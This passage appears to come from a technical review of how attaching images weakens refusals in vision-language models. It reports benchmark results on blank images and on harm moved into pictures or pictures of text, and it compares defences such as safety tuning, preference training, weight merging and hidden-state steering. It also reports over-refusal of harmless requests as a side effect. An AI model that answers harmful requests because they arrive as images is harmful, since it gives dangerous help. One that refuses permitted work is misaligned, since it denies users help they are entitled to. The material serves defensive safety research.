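A blank image weakened refusals about as much as a real one, while a caption made little difference. In these models, the loss of refusals depended more on the presence of visual tokens than on what the image showed. The effect was smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusals. On these prompts, LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe-response rate rose from 12.7% without an image to 23.9% with a blank one.

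Newer models hold up much better. Li and colleagues sent 472 harmful requests to ten models, whose refusal rates on text alone appear in the previous section, and repeated the requests with several kinds of image. These are the refusal rates for all ten models together and for the three that changed most:

| | Text alone | Blank image | Ordinary photo | Harmful picture | Picture of harmful text |
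|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 92.6% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

On average, adding a blank image barely changed the refusal rate. With a harmful picture, Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell by about 14 points, and in about half of the cases where it stopped refusing, it mentioned the picture before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image.

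Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse as text, so their results apply to clear-cut cases. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that borderline requests are more sensitive. An irrelevant image may therefore still change whether a newer model refuses a borderline request, even if it has little effect on an openly harmful one.

### Moving the harm into the image

Zhang and colleagues ran the harder test in August 2026, as groundwork for their method, MMAligner. They used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set with a text version and an image version of each request.

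| Model | Refused as text | Refused with image | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The average refusal rate of the four open models fell from 57.5% to 25.9%, which means more than half of the refusals disappeared. Zhang and colleagues write this as a fall of 31.61%, but that figure is in percentage points. The two commercial models' refusal rates fell by nearly as much, so the problem is not confined to small open models.

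A model might also fail to refuse because it did not understand what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues checked that the two versions of each request had the same intent. They also had GPT-5.4-mini classify the open models' non-refusals by whether they addressed the harmful intent. LLaVA addressed it at least partly in 83% of its non-refusals, and the other three models did so in 94% to 98% of theirs.

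These percentages appear to come from small samples. For LLaVA-NeXT, the reported 25%, 68.75% and 6.25% match 4, 11 and 1 answers out of 16, although the model failed to refuse more than 900 requests. The check makes it unlikely that the models usually missed the intent of the requests, but this is less certain for LLaVA-NeXT if its sample was that small. Most of its checked answers addressed the intent only partly, so its low refusal rate probably overstates how much it helped with harmful requests.

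#### Harmful words still trigger refusals

Li and colleagues also tested requests whose text did not reveal the harmful activity and only asked for detailed steps to perform the activity in the image. With pictures of harmful activities, refusal rates ranged from 10% for GLM-4.1V to 93% for Qwen3.5-9B and averaged 65%. When the picture instead contained the harmful request as written text, the average was 88%. The language model receives both kinds of picture as visual tokens, so visual tokens can evidently trigger refusals if the model can read harmful words in them. Some of the difference may be justified, because a picture can show the user's intent less clearly than a sentence.

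*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect of wording. The researchers kept the unsafe image and the intent the same and changed only how the request was phrased. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, openly harmful wording moved the hidden states substantially towards refusal. These models can still refuse when the prompt includes an image, but their refusals rely heavily on harmful words in the text.

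But a model should not refuse just because an image is harmful. When Li and colleagues paired harmful pictures with unrelated harmless questions, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Answering such questions is usually right, though the researchers present the low rates as evidence that harmful images rarely trigger refusals. Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused 42% of the questions, was overcautious.

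#### The exception in SafeMT

If images weaken refusals, describing the image in words should restore some of them. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeMT* with MM-SafetyBench. They had InternVL3-78B write a detailed description of each image and told the models to answer the original question from the description. Every open model they compared, except the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, was safer with the descriptions than with the images.

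Zhu and colleagues do not explain the exception. The architecture is probably not the whole reason, because the 11-billion-parameter version has the same type of vision encoder and also builds on Llama 3.1, yet lost 27 points in Zhang and colleagues' test. A description can also be more explicit than the image it replaces, so the two inputs may differ in more than format.

On single harmful requests with an image, the larger Llama model had the lowest unsafe-response rate of the 17 models in *SafeMT*, at 10.7%, but its rate was 42.2% in eight-turn conversations. The longer conversations used role play and other ways around refusals, so length alone may not explain the rise. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that models answered harmful requests more readily after describing a sensitive image.

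### Whether images move hidden states away from refusal

A common explanation for these failures is that an image moves the model's hidden states out of the region where its safety training took effect. Liu and colleagues proposed this in the 2024 paper that introduced CMRM, a way of correcting hidden states while a model runs. They plotted the hidden state at the last position of each prompt along the two directions in which it varied most. Prompts with an image, even a blank one, clustered separately from text-only prompts.

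They model the hidden state for a question $x$ with an image as

$$h(x,\text{img}) = h^*(x,\text{img}) + \alpha\,[\,h(x,\text{img}') - h(x)\,].$$

Here $\text{img}'$ is a meaningless image, and the bracketed term is the shift it causes. The ideal state $h^*$ would contain the useful information from the image without this shift, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift.

On their own, separate clusters are weak evidence that images affect refusals, since a model has to represent images somehow and the clusters would probably differ anyway. Reversing the shift is a better test. Suppose a model refuses when its hidden state scores above 3 along the refusal direction, and harmful text requests score 4 while harmless ones score 0. If every image subtracts 2, harmful image requests score 2 and harmless ones −2, so the model answers both. Adding 2 back makes it refuse only the harmful ones. But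 if the model doesn't detect the harmful object, both kinds of request score 0, and adding a constant would make the model refuse both or neither.

When Liu and colleagues reversed the shift separately for each input, the unsafe-response rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 61.5% to about 3%, while its score on a general image benchmark fell only from 79.2 to 77.3. This is good evidence that the explanation holds when the user attaches an irrelevant image. However, all the harm in these requests was in the text, so the model never had to recognise anything dangerous in the image.

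#### The refusal boundary

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's refusal mechanism still works when the prompt contains an image. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless text requests from the average for harmful ones that the model refused. Then they shifted the hidden states of 20 harmless requests along this direction until the model refused each one. They took the median distance as the refusal boundary and repeated the procedure to get a separate boundary for requests with images.

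On 50 other harmless image requests, they pushed the hidden states by that distance in different directions:

| Direction of the push | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Away from refusal | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| At right angles | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The refusal rates in the top row are high partly because the team chose the distance at which harmless requests start to be refused. The contrast with the other two rows is more informative, because it shows that a direction found from text alone still controls refusals when there is an image.

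Most harmful image requests did not reach the boundary. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests were beyond it, compared with 43% of the image versions. The figures were 89% and 52% for Llama 3.2 Vision, and about 32% and almost zero for the two LLaVA models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image shifts harmful requests across a working boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Their measurements establish that the boundary works and that the requests land on the harmless side, but not why they land there. A model that overlooked the bomb in a photo would also have a hidden state on the harmless side.

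#### Drift that blurs the boundary

Stronger evidence for a shift comes from Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They studied three models that accept text, images and audio, and included requests whose harmful content was not in the text. For each model, they estimated two directions in the hidden states:

- a refusal direction $r$, from harmful text requests that the model answered to those that it refused
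- a drift direction $g$, from text requests to matching multimodal ones, with any part along $r$ removed.

The further an input had moved along $g$, the more the refused and answered harmful requests overlapped along $r$, and the more harmful requests the model answered. Images without text drifted furthest in the model whose results the paper plots. On this account, the input lands on the wrong side of the boundary, and the boundary itself also becomes less clear.

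The drift could still be a side effect, since inputs that drift far may also be harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues therefore subtracted part of $g$ from the hidden states. The models generally gave fewer harmful answers, even though $g$ is at right angles to $r$, so subtracting it doesn't move the hidden states towards refusal at that layer. In later layers, the hidden states of harmful inputs moved towards refusal much more than those of harmless inputs did. The hidden states must therefore have already contained some information about the harm that was not affecting the models' answers. Subtracting too much of $g$ damaged the models' general abilities, so the drift also carries information needed for those abilities.

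#### Images that already point towards refusal

D'Incà and colleagues asked models to caption safe and unsafe images and compared the hidden states with a refusal direction taken from text. In Gemma 3 4B, the hidden states for both kinds of image already pointed strongly towards refusal, which does not fit a simple shift away from refusal. Amplifying their component along this direction at layer 10 made the model refuse to caption 96.4% of the safe images.

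The cause was a component that all images had in common. D'Incà and colleagues estimated it by averaging the hidden states for images of random colours, then subtracted it. After the subtraction, unsafe images leaned towards refusal and safe ones towards acceptance. The separation between safe and unsafe images also improved in Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B, where it had been weak.

An image request's raw position along a text-based refusal direction therefore poorly predicts whether a model will refuse it. MMAligner (Zhang et al.) avoids part of this problem by measuring each image request's position relative to that of the average harmless image request. After such a correction, the direction seems to carry information about harm in images, which supports the view that text and images share part of the refusal mechanism.

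### Whether the model overlooks the harmful object

Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*. They argue that the model gives too little attention to the dangerous part of the image to recognise that the request is harmful. They showed LLaVA-1.5 7B pictures of ordinary objects, such as chairs, and dangerous ones, such as firearms, and asked "How can I make the item in the image?" Because the question was always the same, whether the model should refuse depended only on the image.

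The model gave the objects little attention, and its hidden states for safe and dangerous objects were hard to tell apart. To measure the separation at each layer, Park and colleagues used the Fisher discriminant ratio,

$$\mathrm{FDR} = (\mu_s-\mu_u)^{\top}(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_u+\epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_s-\mu_u),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states for safe ($s$) and unsafe ($u$) objects, and the small term $\epsilon I$ keeps the calculation stable. The ratio is high when the two means are far apart compared with the spread around them. With a single number per hidden state, means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1 give a ratio of 2. If the variances are 4, the ratio falls to 0.5.

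Telling the model to refuse unsafe requests made its answers about both chairs and firearms look more like refusals, so it did not improve the separation between them. Adding a short written description of the image did improve the separation, and using the instruction and the description together helped most.

This doesn't prove that attention was the problem, because the description also puts the name of the dangerous object into the text, where refusals work best. Park and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the image and keeping the description. The separation fell again, so the model was also using something from the image. Their analysis of hidden states used one 2023 model, which refused almost none of Zhang and colleagues' image requests. Newer models may behave differently.

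A blank image contains nothing to overlook, so a model overlooking image content can't explain why blank images weaken refusals. That explanation is more plausible when the harm is in the picture, but the models in Zhang and colleagues' test usually addressed the harmful intent in their answers, so they must have recognised it by then.

Both observations could be true if information about the harmful object arrives too late to trigger a refusal. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, changes to the image had little effect at the answer position until the late layers, while the layers that researchers have linked to refusals tend to be nearer the middle. A model might therefore identify the bomb early enough to describe how to make it but too late to refuse. Testing this would require tracing the layer at which this information reaches the last prompt position, both in requests the model refuses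 and in those it answers.

### Tracing the problem to the connector stage

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) link the loss of refusals to the connector stage, an early step in training. They argue that this stage leaves visual tokens too far from text, that the gap lasts through instruction tuning, and that narrowing it makes the finished model safer.

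#### Correlations over a handful of models

The researchers measured the gap between image and text representations with MIR, where lower values mean a smaller gap. To test safety, they used 750 harmful prompts from the HADES benchmark, each with a related image from the web. They ran this test only after instruction tuning, because a model cannot follow requests properly before then.

MIR after the connector stage had a correlation of 0.78 with the later unsafe-response rate, compared with 0.71 for MIR after instruction tuning. The two MIR measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

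The number of models is very small. The paper mentions five and names four, while a table in the appendix lists six:

| Model | MIR after connector stage | MIR after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| LLaVA 13B, tuned with LoRA | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA 7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA 7B, tuned with LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| "US" | 2.27 | 1.85 |

The LLaVA models share connectors in pairs, so the table has only four different values after the connector stage. The last row appears to be the team's own model. The correlation between the two columns is 0.90, not the published 0.93, which may come from a different set of models.

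Even with six independent models, a correlation of 0.78 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.97. The models also differ in other ways. LLaVA 13B has a smaller gap than LLaVA 7B and was safer in Liu and colleagues' tests, but its language model is also larger. The correlations are a reason to run an experiment, but they are weak evidence about the cause.

#### A penalty on the distance between images and text

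Yang and colleagues ran that experiment by adding a penalty to the connector stage. They call the method ReGap, a name that Guo and colleagues later gave to a different method, which corrects hidden states while the model runs. For an image with visual tokens $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and a caption with word embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the penalty is the average squared distance over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a-t_b\rVert^2.$$

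The connector then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ is the usual captioning loss. The penalty starts out much larger than the captioning loss. The team therefore sets $\alpha$ to the ratio of the two during a warm-up period, so that they have about the same influence, and keeps it fixed afterwards. They did not use MIR itself as the penalty because it requires a matrix square root, which is slow and numerically unstable.

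Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as a fine-grained match between images and text, but it does not match patches to words. If $\bar t$ is the average word embedding of the caption, the penalty equals

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\lVert v_a-\bar t\,\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert t_b-\bar t\,\rVert^2.$$

For example, take visual tokens at 10 and 14 and words at 1 and 3. The four squared distances are 81, 49, 169 and 121, which average 105. The mean of the words is 2, so the formula also gives $(64+144)/2 + (1+1)/2 = 105$.

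The word embeddings are frozen, so the second term does not change and the penalty pulls every visual token towards the average of the caption's word embeddings. On its own, the penalty would make all the visual tokens of an image identical, and only the captioning loss keeps them distinct. PORTAL, the untrained connector from Gröger and colleagues, would be a useful comparison because it gives visual tokens the same average as the word embeddings but keeps them spread out.

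#### Effect on unsafe responses

The main test used LLaVA-1.5 7B with LoRA modules for instruction tuning. The table compares it with Vicuna 7B, its original language model, on text alone. The figures are rates of unsafe responses, as judged by a model trained on human feedback about harmful content.

| Test | Vicuna, text alone | LLaVA | LLaVA with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web images | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
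| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, original images | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated images | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, images of text | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

The penalty lowered the average by 5.6 points, which is about 15% of the 38-point difference between LLaVA and Vicuna. The penalty couldn't be expected to close the whole difference, because Vicuna had not been through visual training. The 38 points therefore include both the effect of the image and the loss of refusals that instruction tuning caused in the language model.

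Most of the benefit was on HADES, where the average fell by 10.8 points, compared with 1.6 on the other four tests. HADES prompts generally state the harmful request in words, such as asking for the best way to abandon a pet, while MM-SafetyBench and FigStep put the harm in the image. FigStep, where the score barely changed, shows the model a harmful request as a picture of text and asks it to fill in the details. Bringing visual tokens closer to text seems to reduce the disturbance from adding an image, but it does much less to make the model refuse when the harm is in the image.

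The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how safe the model became. If "US" in the appendix refers to the LLaVA model with the penalty, its MIR after instruction tuning was 1.85, well below ShareGPT4V's 2.53. Yet it gave unsafe answers to 52.0% of the HADES prompts with web images, compared with 47.2% for ShareGPT4V.

The penalty had larger effects on Yang and colleagues' two other models. ShareGPT4V's average over the same seven tests fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and its FigStep score fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. MiniGPT-4, which has a Q-Former, fell from 54.4% to 30.1% on the HADES tests but could not follow the instructions in the other tests. The team trained ShareGPT4V on a quarter of its usual data and MiniGPT-4 on the part of its data that was still available. They checked that the two models' answers were reasonable but report no general benchmark scores for them, so it is unclear whether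 either lost ability as it became safer.

For LLaVA, the reported average over ten general benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5. However, the individual scores in the same table average 47.1 and 46.5, which would make the loss about half a point. Scores on questions about text in photographs fell most, from 58.2 to 55.6. The penalty may make image patches more alike, which would hurt reading because it depends on small differences between patches.

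#### Where to apply the penalty

Yang and colleagues also tried the penalty in other places. The table gives unsafe-response rates on two of the HADES tests.

| Where they applied the penalty | Web images | Original images |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Language model's input, connector stage | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| First three layers, connector stage | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Last layer, connector stage | 63.5% | 69.7% |
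| During instruction tuning | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Applying the penalty to the language model's input vectors worked best. The connector produces these vectors directly, but it can influence the hidden states in deeper layers only through the frozen language model. During instruction tuning, the penalty could make the model produce useless output, and it brought little benefit even at a very small weight. Applying the penalty to only some of the 576 visual tokens gave worse results than using all of them and saved almost no time, since the full penalty lengthened training by only about 5%.

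#### The claim of parity with text

In Yang and colleagues' results, the model gives unsafe responses more often than Vicuna does on text, even when the penalty is combined with existing defences. The best combination adds SimCLIP, an image encoder trained to resist adversarial images, and has an average unsafe-response rate of 33.5%, compared with 12.4% for Vicuna. The rates are close on only one test, HADES with adversarial images, at 29.1% and 26.1%. On FigStep, they are 44.0% and 0.5%. These results contradict the claim Yang and colleagues make in their introduction that combining the penalty with existing defences achieves safety "on par with text-only LLMs across all evaluated benchmarks".

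Combining SimCLIP with the penalty works better than using either alone. SimCLIP alone lowered LLaVA's average by 6.2 points and the penalty alone lowered it by 5.6, but together they lowered it by 16.9. The paper does not explain why the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. It also reports only one result for each setting, so some of the difference could be variation between training runs.

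## Keeping or restoring refusals

Narrowing the distance between visual tokens and text during the connector stage removed only a small part of the unsafe responses. After that stage, developers can also change the instruction data, train the finished model again, average its weights with another model's, or correct its hidden states while it runs. With any of these methods, the model may still answer harmful requests or may refuse harmless ones.

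Lee and colleagues, who measured the loss of refusals in LLaMA-2 Chat, compared several of these remedies on the same benchmarks. Visual accuracy in the table is the average of the MMBench, MME and SEED-Bench scores.

| Model | Unsafe on text | Unsafe on images | Over-refusal | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat after visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
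| Safety tuning afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Merged weights | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6% |
| Tulu-2 after visual training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| Preference training on text | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| Preference training on images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

The last two rows start from Tulu-2, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2 but had no preference training. They should be compared with the Tulu-2 baseline, not the LLaMA-2 rows.

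### Mixing safety examples into visual training

VLGuard pairs questions about images with safe target answers, including refusals. Lee and colleagues added it to LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and trained on the mixture with the ordinary next-token loss. The model almost stopped giving unsafe responses to image requests and lost hardly any accuracy, but its unsafe-response rate on text requests fell by less than ten points.

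The image average also obscures poor performance on SIUO, a benchmark where the image and text each look harmless but are dangerous together. The model gave unsafe answers to 39.5% of SIUO requests, compared with none on FigStep.

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak text-only result to a conflict between learning to answer and learning to refuse. A simpler explanation is that VLGuard's examples come with images, so the model may have learned to refuse mainly when it receives one. Adding harmful requests without images to the training mixture would test this.

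Microsoft appears to train its Phi-4 vision models this way, including the 2026 reasoning model, with safety material among the instruction data.

### Safety tuning after visual training

The same VLGuard data had a much stronger effect when Lee and colleagues used it alone, after visual training. The extra stage took about an hour on four H100 GPUs, while the visual training took six. Unsafe responses fell below 1% on both text and images, so image examples can restore text refusals if the model is trained on them last.

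However, the model then refused 73.2% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The original LLaMA-2 Chat had refused 68.0%, so the tuning roughly restored that rate. With Vicuna, the tuning raised the rate to 92.8%, far above the original model's 27.3%.

The fall in visual accuracy comes almost entirely from one benchmark. MMBench fell from 65.3% to 60.1% and SEED-Bench from 67.1% to 64.3%, while MME fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its visual training, but MME asks yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.0% means the model almost never gave an answer the scoring program accepted, so it was probably refusing or answering in the wrong form.

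Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, found similar side effects with SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday questions about real photographs. One question shows a potted plant on an air conditioner and asks whether the plant makes the room look better. A good answer warns that vibration could make the pot fall, and a bare refusal counts as wrong. After VLGuard tuning, Llama 3.2 Vision answered only 54.5% of the harmless questions, down from 94.0%, and its warnings about real dangers did not improve. But Qwen2.5-VL's rate of adequate warnings rose from 33.0% to 43.5%.

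MMAligner, the method from Zhang and colleagues, aims for a smaller change. It measures how far an image request $x$ lies beyond the refusal boundary,

$$\delta(x) = s(x) - \tau,$$

where $s(x)$ is the request's position along the refusal direction, relative to the average harmless image request, and $\tau$ is the boundary. If the boundary is at 3 and a harmful request is at 1, then $\delta = -2$ and training pushes the request up. A second penalty discourages moving it much too far, which could garble the output, and others hold harmless requests near their original hidden states.

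Zhang and colleagues report an average refusal rate of 99% on harmful image requests across four models, with less than 2% loss of general ability. They assume the harmful intent could also be put into words, and exclude dangers that exist only in the visual content.

Some developers already do much of their tuning after the main visual training. For example, any refusals in Moonshot's text-only tuning data for Kimi K2.5 would have come after most of the visual training.

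### Preference training

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same request and teaches it to favour the better one. Lee and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.47 if training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3.

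Training on SafeRLHF, a text-only preference set, lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 24 points for text prompts but by fewer than five for images. Training on SPA-VL, a set of more than 100,000 image questions with paired answers, reduced unsafe responses to both. However, it also raised over-refusal from 14.4% to 42.0% and lowered the MME benchmark score from 63.2% to 50.2%. Each training run took about 18 hours.

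Two of the published averages look slightly wrong. The SPA-VL model's 19.5% on text would be about 23% if it were weighted like the other rows. The SafeRLHF model's separate visual scores average 64.9%, not 63.4%, so training on text preferences may have barely reduced visual accuracy.

Of the three training sets Lou and colleagues evaluated on SaLAD, only SPA-VL improved every model they tried. The rate of adequate warnings rose from 32.0% to 41.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision and from 28.5% to 42.5% for InternVL2.5, but by only two points for Qwen2.5-VL. All three models still answered at least 99% of the harmless questions. The over-refusal that Lee and colleagues found did not appear, perhaps because these questions seldom sound dangerous.

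Safety training on images may not extend to other inputs. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on 1,000 examples from either VLGuard or SPA-VL. Unsafe responses to images fell from 82.1% to 34.1% with VLGuard and 63.2% with SPA-VL, but unsafe responses to video rose from 65.6% to 72.8% and 88.6%. The samples were small, so training on the full datasets might work better.

### Merging weights

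Lee and colleagues then tried to keep the benefit of safety tuning without the damage. They trained two models from the same visually trained LLaMA-2, one on VLGuard and the other on 46,000 conversations about images, and averaged their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}.$$

The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.4. Because both models started from the same weights $\theta_0$, the formula can also be written in terms of what each training run changed:

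$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + 0.4\,\Delta_{\text{safety}} + 0.6\,\Delta_{\text{chat}}.$$

The merged model thus kept 40% of the weight change from safety tuning, yet it was as safe as the fully tuned model and recovered about 88% of the lost visual accuracy. This suggests that safety tuning had changed the weights more than necessary. Merging the safety-tuned model with $\theta_0$ would show whether the conversations helped or whether shrinking the weight change from safety tuning is enough.

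Lee and colleagues chose the ratio using the same benchmarks on which they reported the result, so the method might do less well on a new test. Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, did slightly worse. Merging the result again with the visually trained Tulu-2 raised accuracy to 63.2%, with about 1% of responses unsafe on both text and images.

The merging results for LLaMA-2 don't cover over-refusal, but the repeat with Vicuna does. Merging cut Vicuna's over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to the original model's rate, and kept unsafe responses at about 1%. But visual accuracy was only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before safety tuning, so merging recovered less than half of the loss. Averaging the two models takes almost no computation, but the developer must train both first.

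### Correcting the model while it runs

A developer who cannot retrain the model can change its hidden states as it processes each request. The four methods below need access to the model's weights and internal computation, so they don't work through an ordinary commercial interface. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also switch these methods off.

#### Steering along the text refusal direction

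MARS, from D'Incà and colleagues, needs harmful examples only as text. It takes the hidden state $h$ at one layer, subtracts the average $\mu$ for images of random colours, and measures the result along the refusal direction $d$, which has length 1. If the value is positive, MARS pushes the hidden state towards refusal. Apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability, the correction is

$$h' = h + r\,d \quad\text{if } (h-\mu)^\top d > 0,$$

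where $r$ is the distance from $h-\mu$ to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text requests and one for refused ones.

Suppose these averages lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and the first number measures refusal. A request at (1, 1) moves to about (2.4, 1). A borderline request at (0.1, 1) moves farther, to about (2.2, 1), while one at (−0.1, 1) doesn't move. A small error near zero can therefore turn an answer into a refusal.

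The table shows refusal rates when D'Incà and colleagues asked models to caption images, along with MMMU scores.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% to 43.3% | 0.1% to 1.3% | 39.8 to 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% to 68.1% | 0.1% to 7.3% | 50.1 to 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% to 70.4% | 0.5% to 10.3% | 51.3 to 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% to 78.5% | 0.1% to 2.2% | 50.8 to 50.8 |
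| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% to 51.1% | 0.1% to 0.6% | 50.8 to 38.2 |

Subtracting the average for coloured images is essential. Without that step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images.

D'Incà and colleagues describe the over-refusal of Qwen3.5 as modest, but the model lost 12.6 points on MMMU and 11.1 on the harder MMMU-Pro. It refused almost none of the safe photographs, so a test on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the over-refusal. Captioning is also an imperfect test of safety, because describing a violent image can be legitimate. The results on HADES are more convincing, because its prompts are requests for harmful help. The share of safe responses on HADES rose from 37.4% to 82.1% for Gemma 3 and from 92.0% to 99.6% for Qwen3-VL.

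#### Drift correction

Guo and colleagues' ReGap subtracts part of the drift direction $g$ from the hidden states. To decide how much to subtract, it first applies a small trial correction and measures how far the request moves towards refusal in a later layer:

$$S(x) = \frac{(\tilde h - h)^\top r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state in that layer, $\tilde h$ is the state after the trial correction, and $r$ is the refusal direction. If the trial correction moves a harmful request's state from 1 to 2.5 along $r$ and a harmless request's state from 0 to 0.2, their scores are 1.5 and 0.2. With a threshold of 1, only the harmful request gets the stronger correction.

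| Model | Unsafe on Omni-SafetyBench images | Unsafe on MM-SafetyBench | MMMU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% to 17.1% | 76.8% to 14.2% | 25.0 to 25.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% to 30.6% | 69.8% to 65.4% | 43.4 to 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% to 48.5% | 58.1% to 36.3% | 50.0 to 50.6 |

Guo and colleagues used other requests from Omni-SafetyBench to estimate the drift direction and set the thresholds, so MM-SafetyBench is the better test of whether the method transfers. The method barely helped MiniCPM on MM-SafetyBench. All three models kept their general ability, but the general-ability benchmarks contain ordinary questions, and Guo and colleagues leave measuring false refusals to later work.

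Unlike MARS, ReGap needs harmful requests in matching text and multimodal versions. It also adds two partial passes through the model before each answer. Total response time rose by 26% for the smallest model and fell by 36% for the largest, possibly because its corrected answers were shorter. Generation itself slowed by 4% to 11%.

#### Risk Awareness Injection

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, change the visual tokens at the language model's input. They collect words for dangerous subjects, such as "violence", and compare each word's embedding $u_k$ with each visual token $v$. When the cosine similarity $c_k$ exceeds a threshold, the method adds some of the word to the token:

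$$v' = v + \sum_{k:\,c_k>\text{threshold}} c_k\,\frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k\rVert}.$$

One approach makes visual hints of danger more like the words that already trigger refusals. On MM-SafetyBench, the reported unsafe-response rate fell from 49.4% to 3.6% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 7.5% to zero for Qwen3-VL. Scores on MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, fell by at most 0.4 points, and responses took 13.2% longer.

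Several patterns in the figures are hard to explain. On MM-SafetyBench, the rates for four competing defences are fixed multiples of the undefended rate (0.90, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.30) across risk categories and all three models. The new method's rates for DeepSeek-VL are all 0.153 times the undefended rate. On MME, the method lowers the celebrity, scene, landmark and artwork scores by exactly the same amounts in Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the results need independent replication before a developer relies on them.

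Another weakness is that Wang and colleagues took the words from the same benchmarks they used to test the method, and an unlisted danger might not match any of them. Neither MME nor MM-Vet shows how the model would treat a harmless question about something like a kitchen knife.

#### Changing the choice of words

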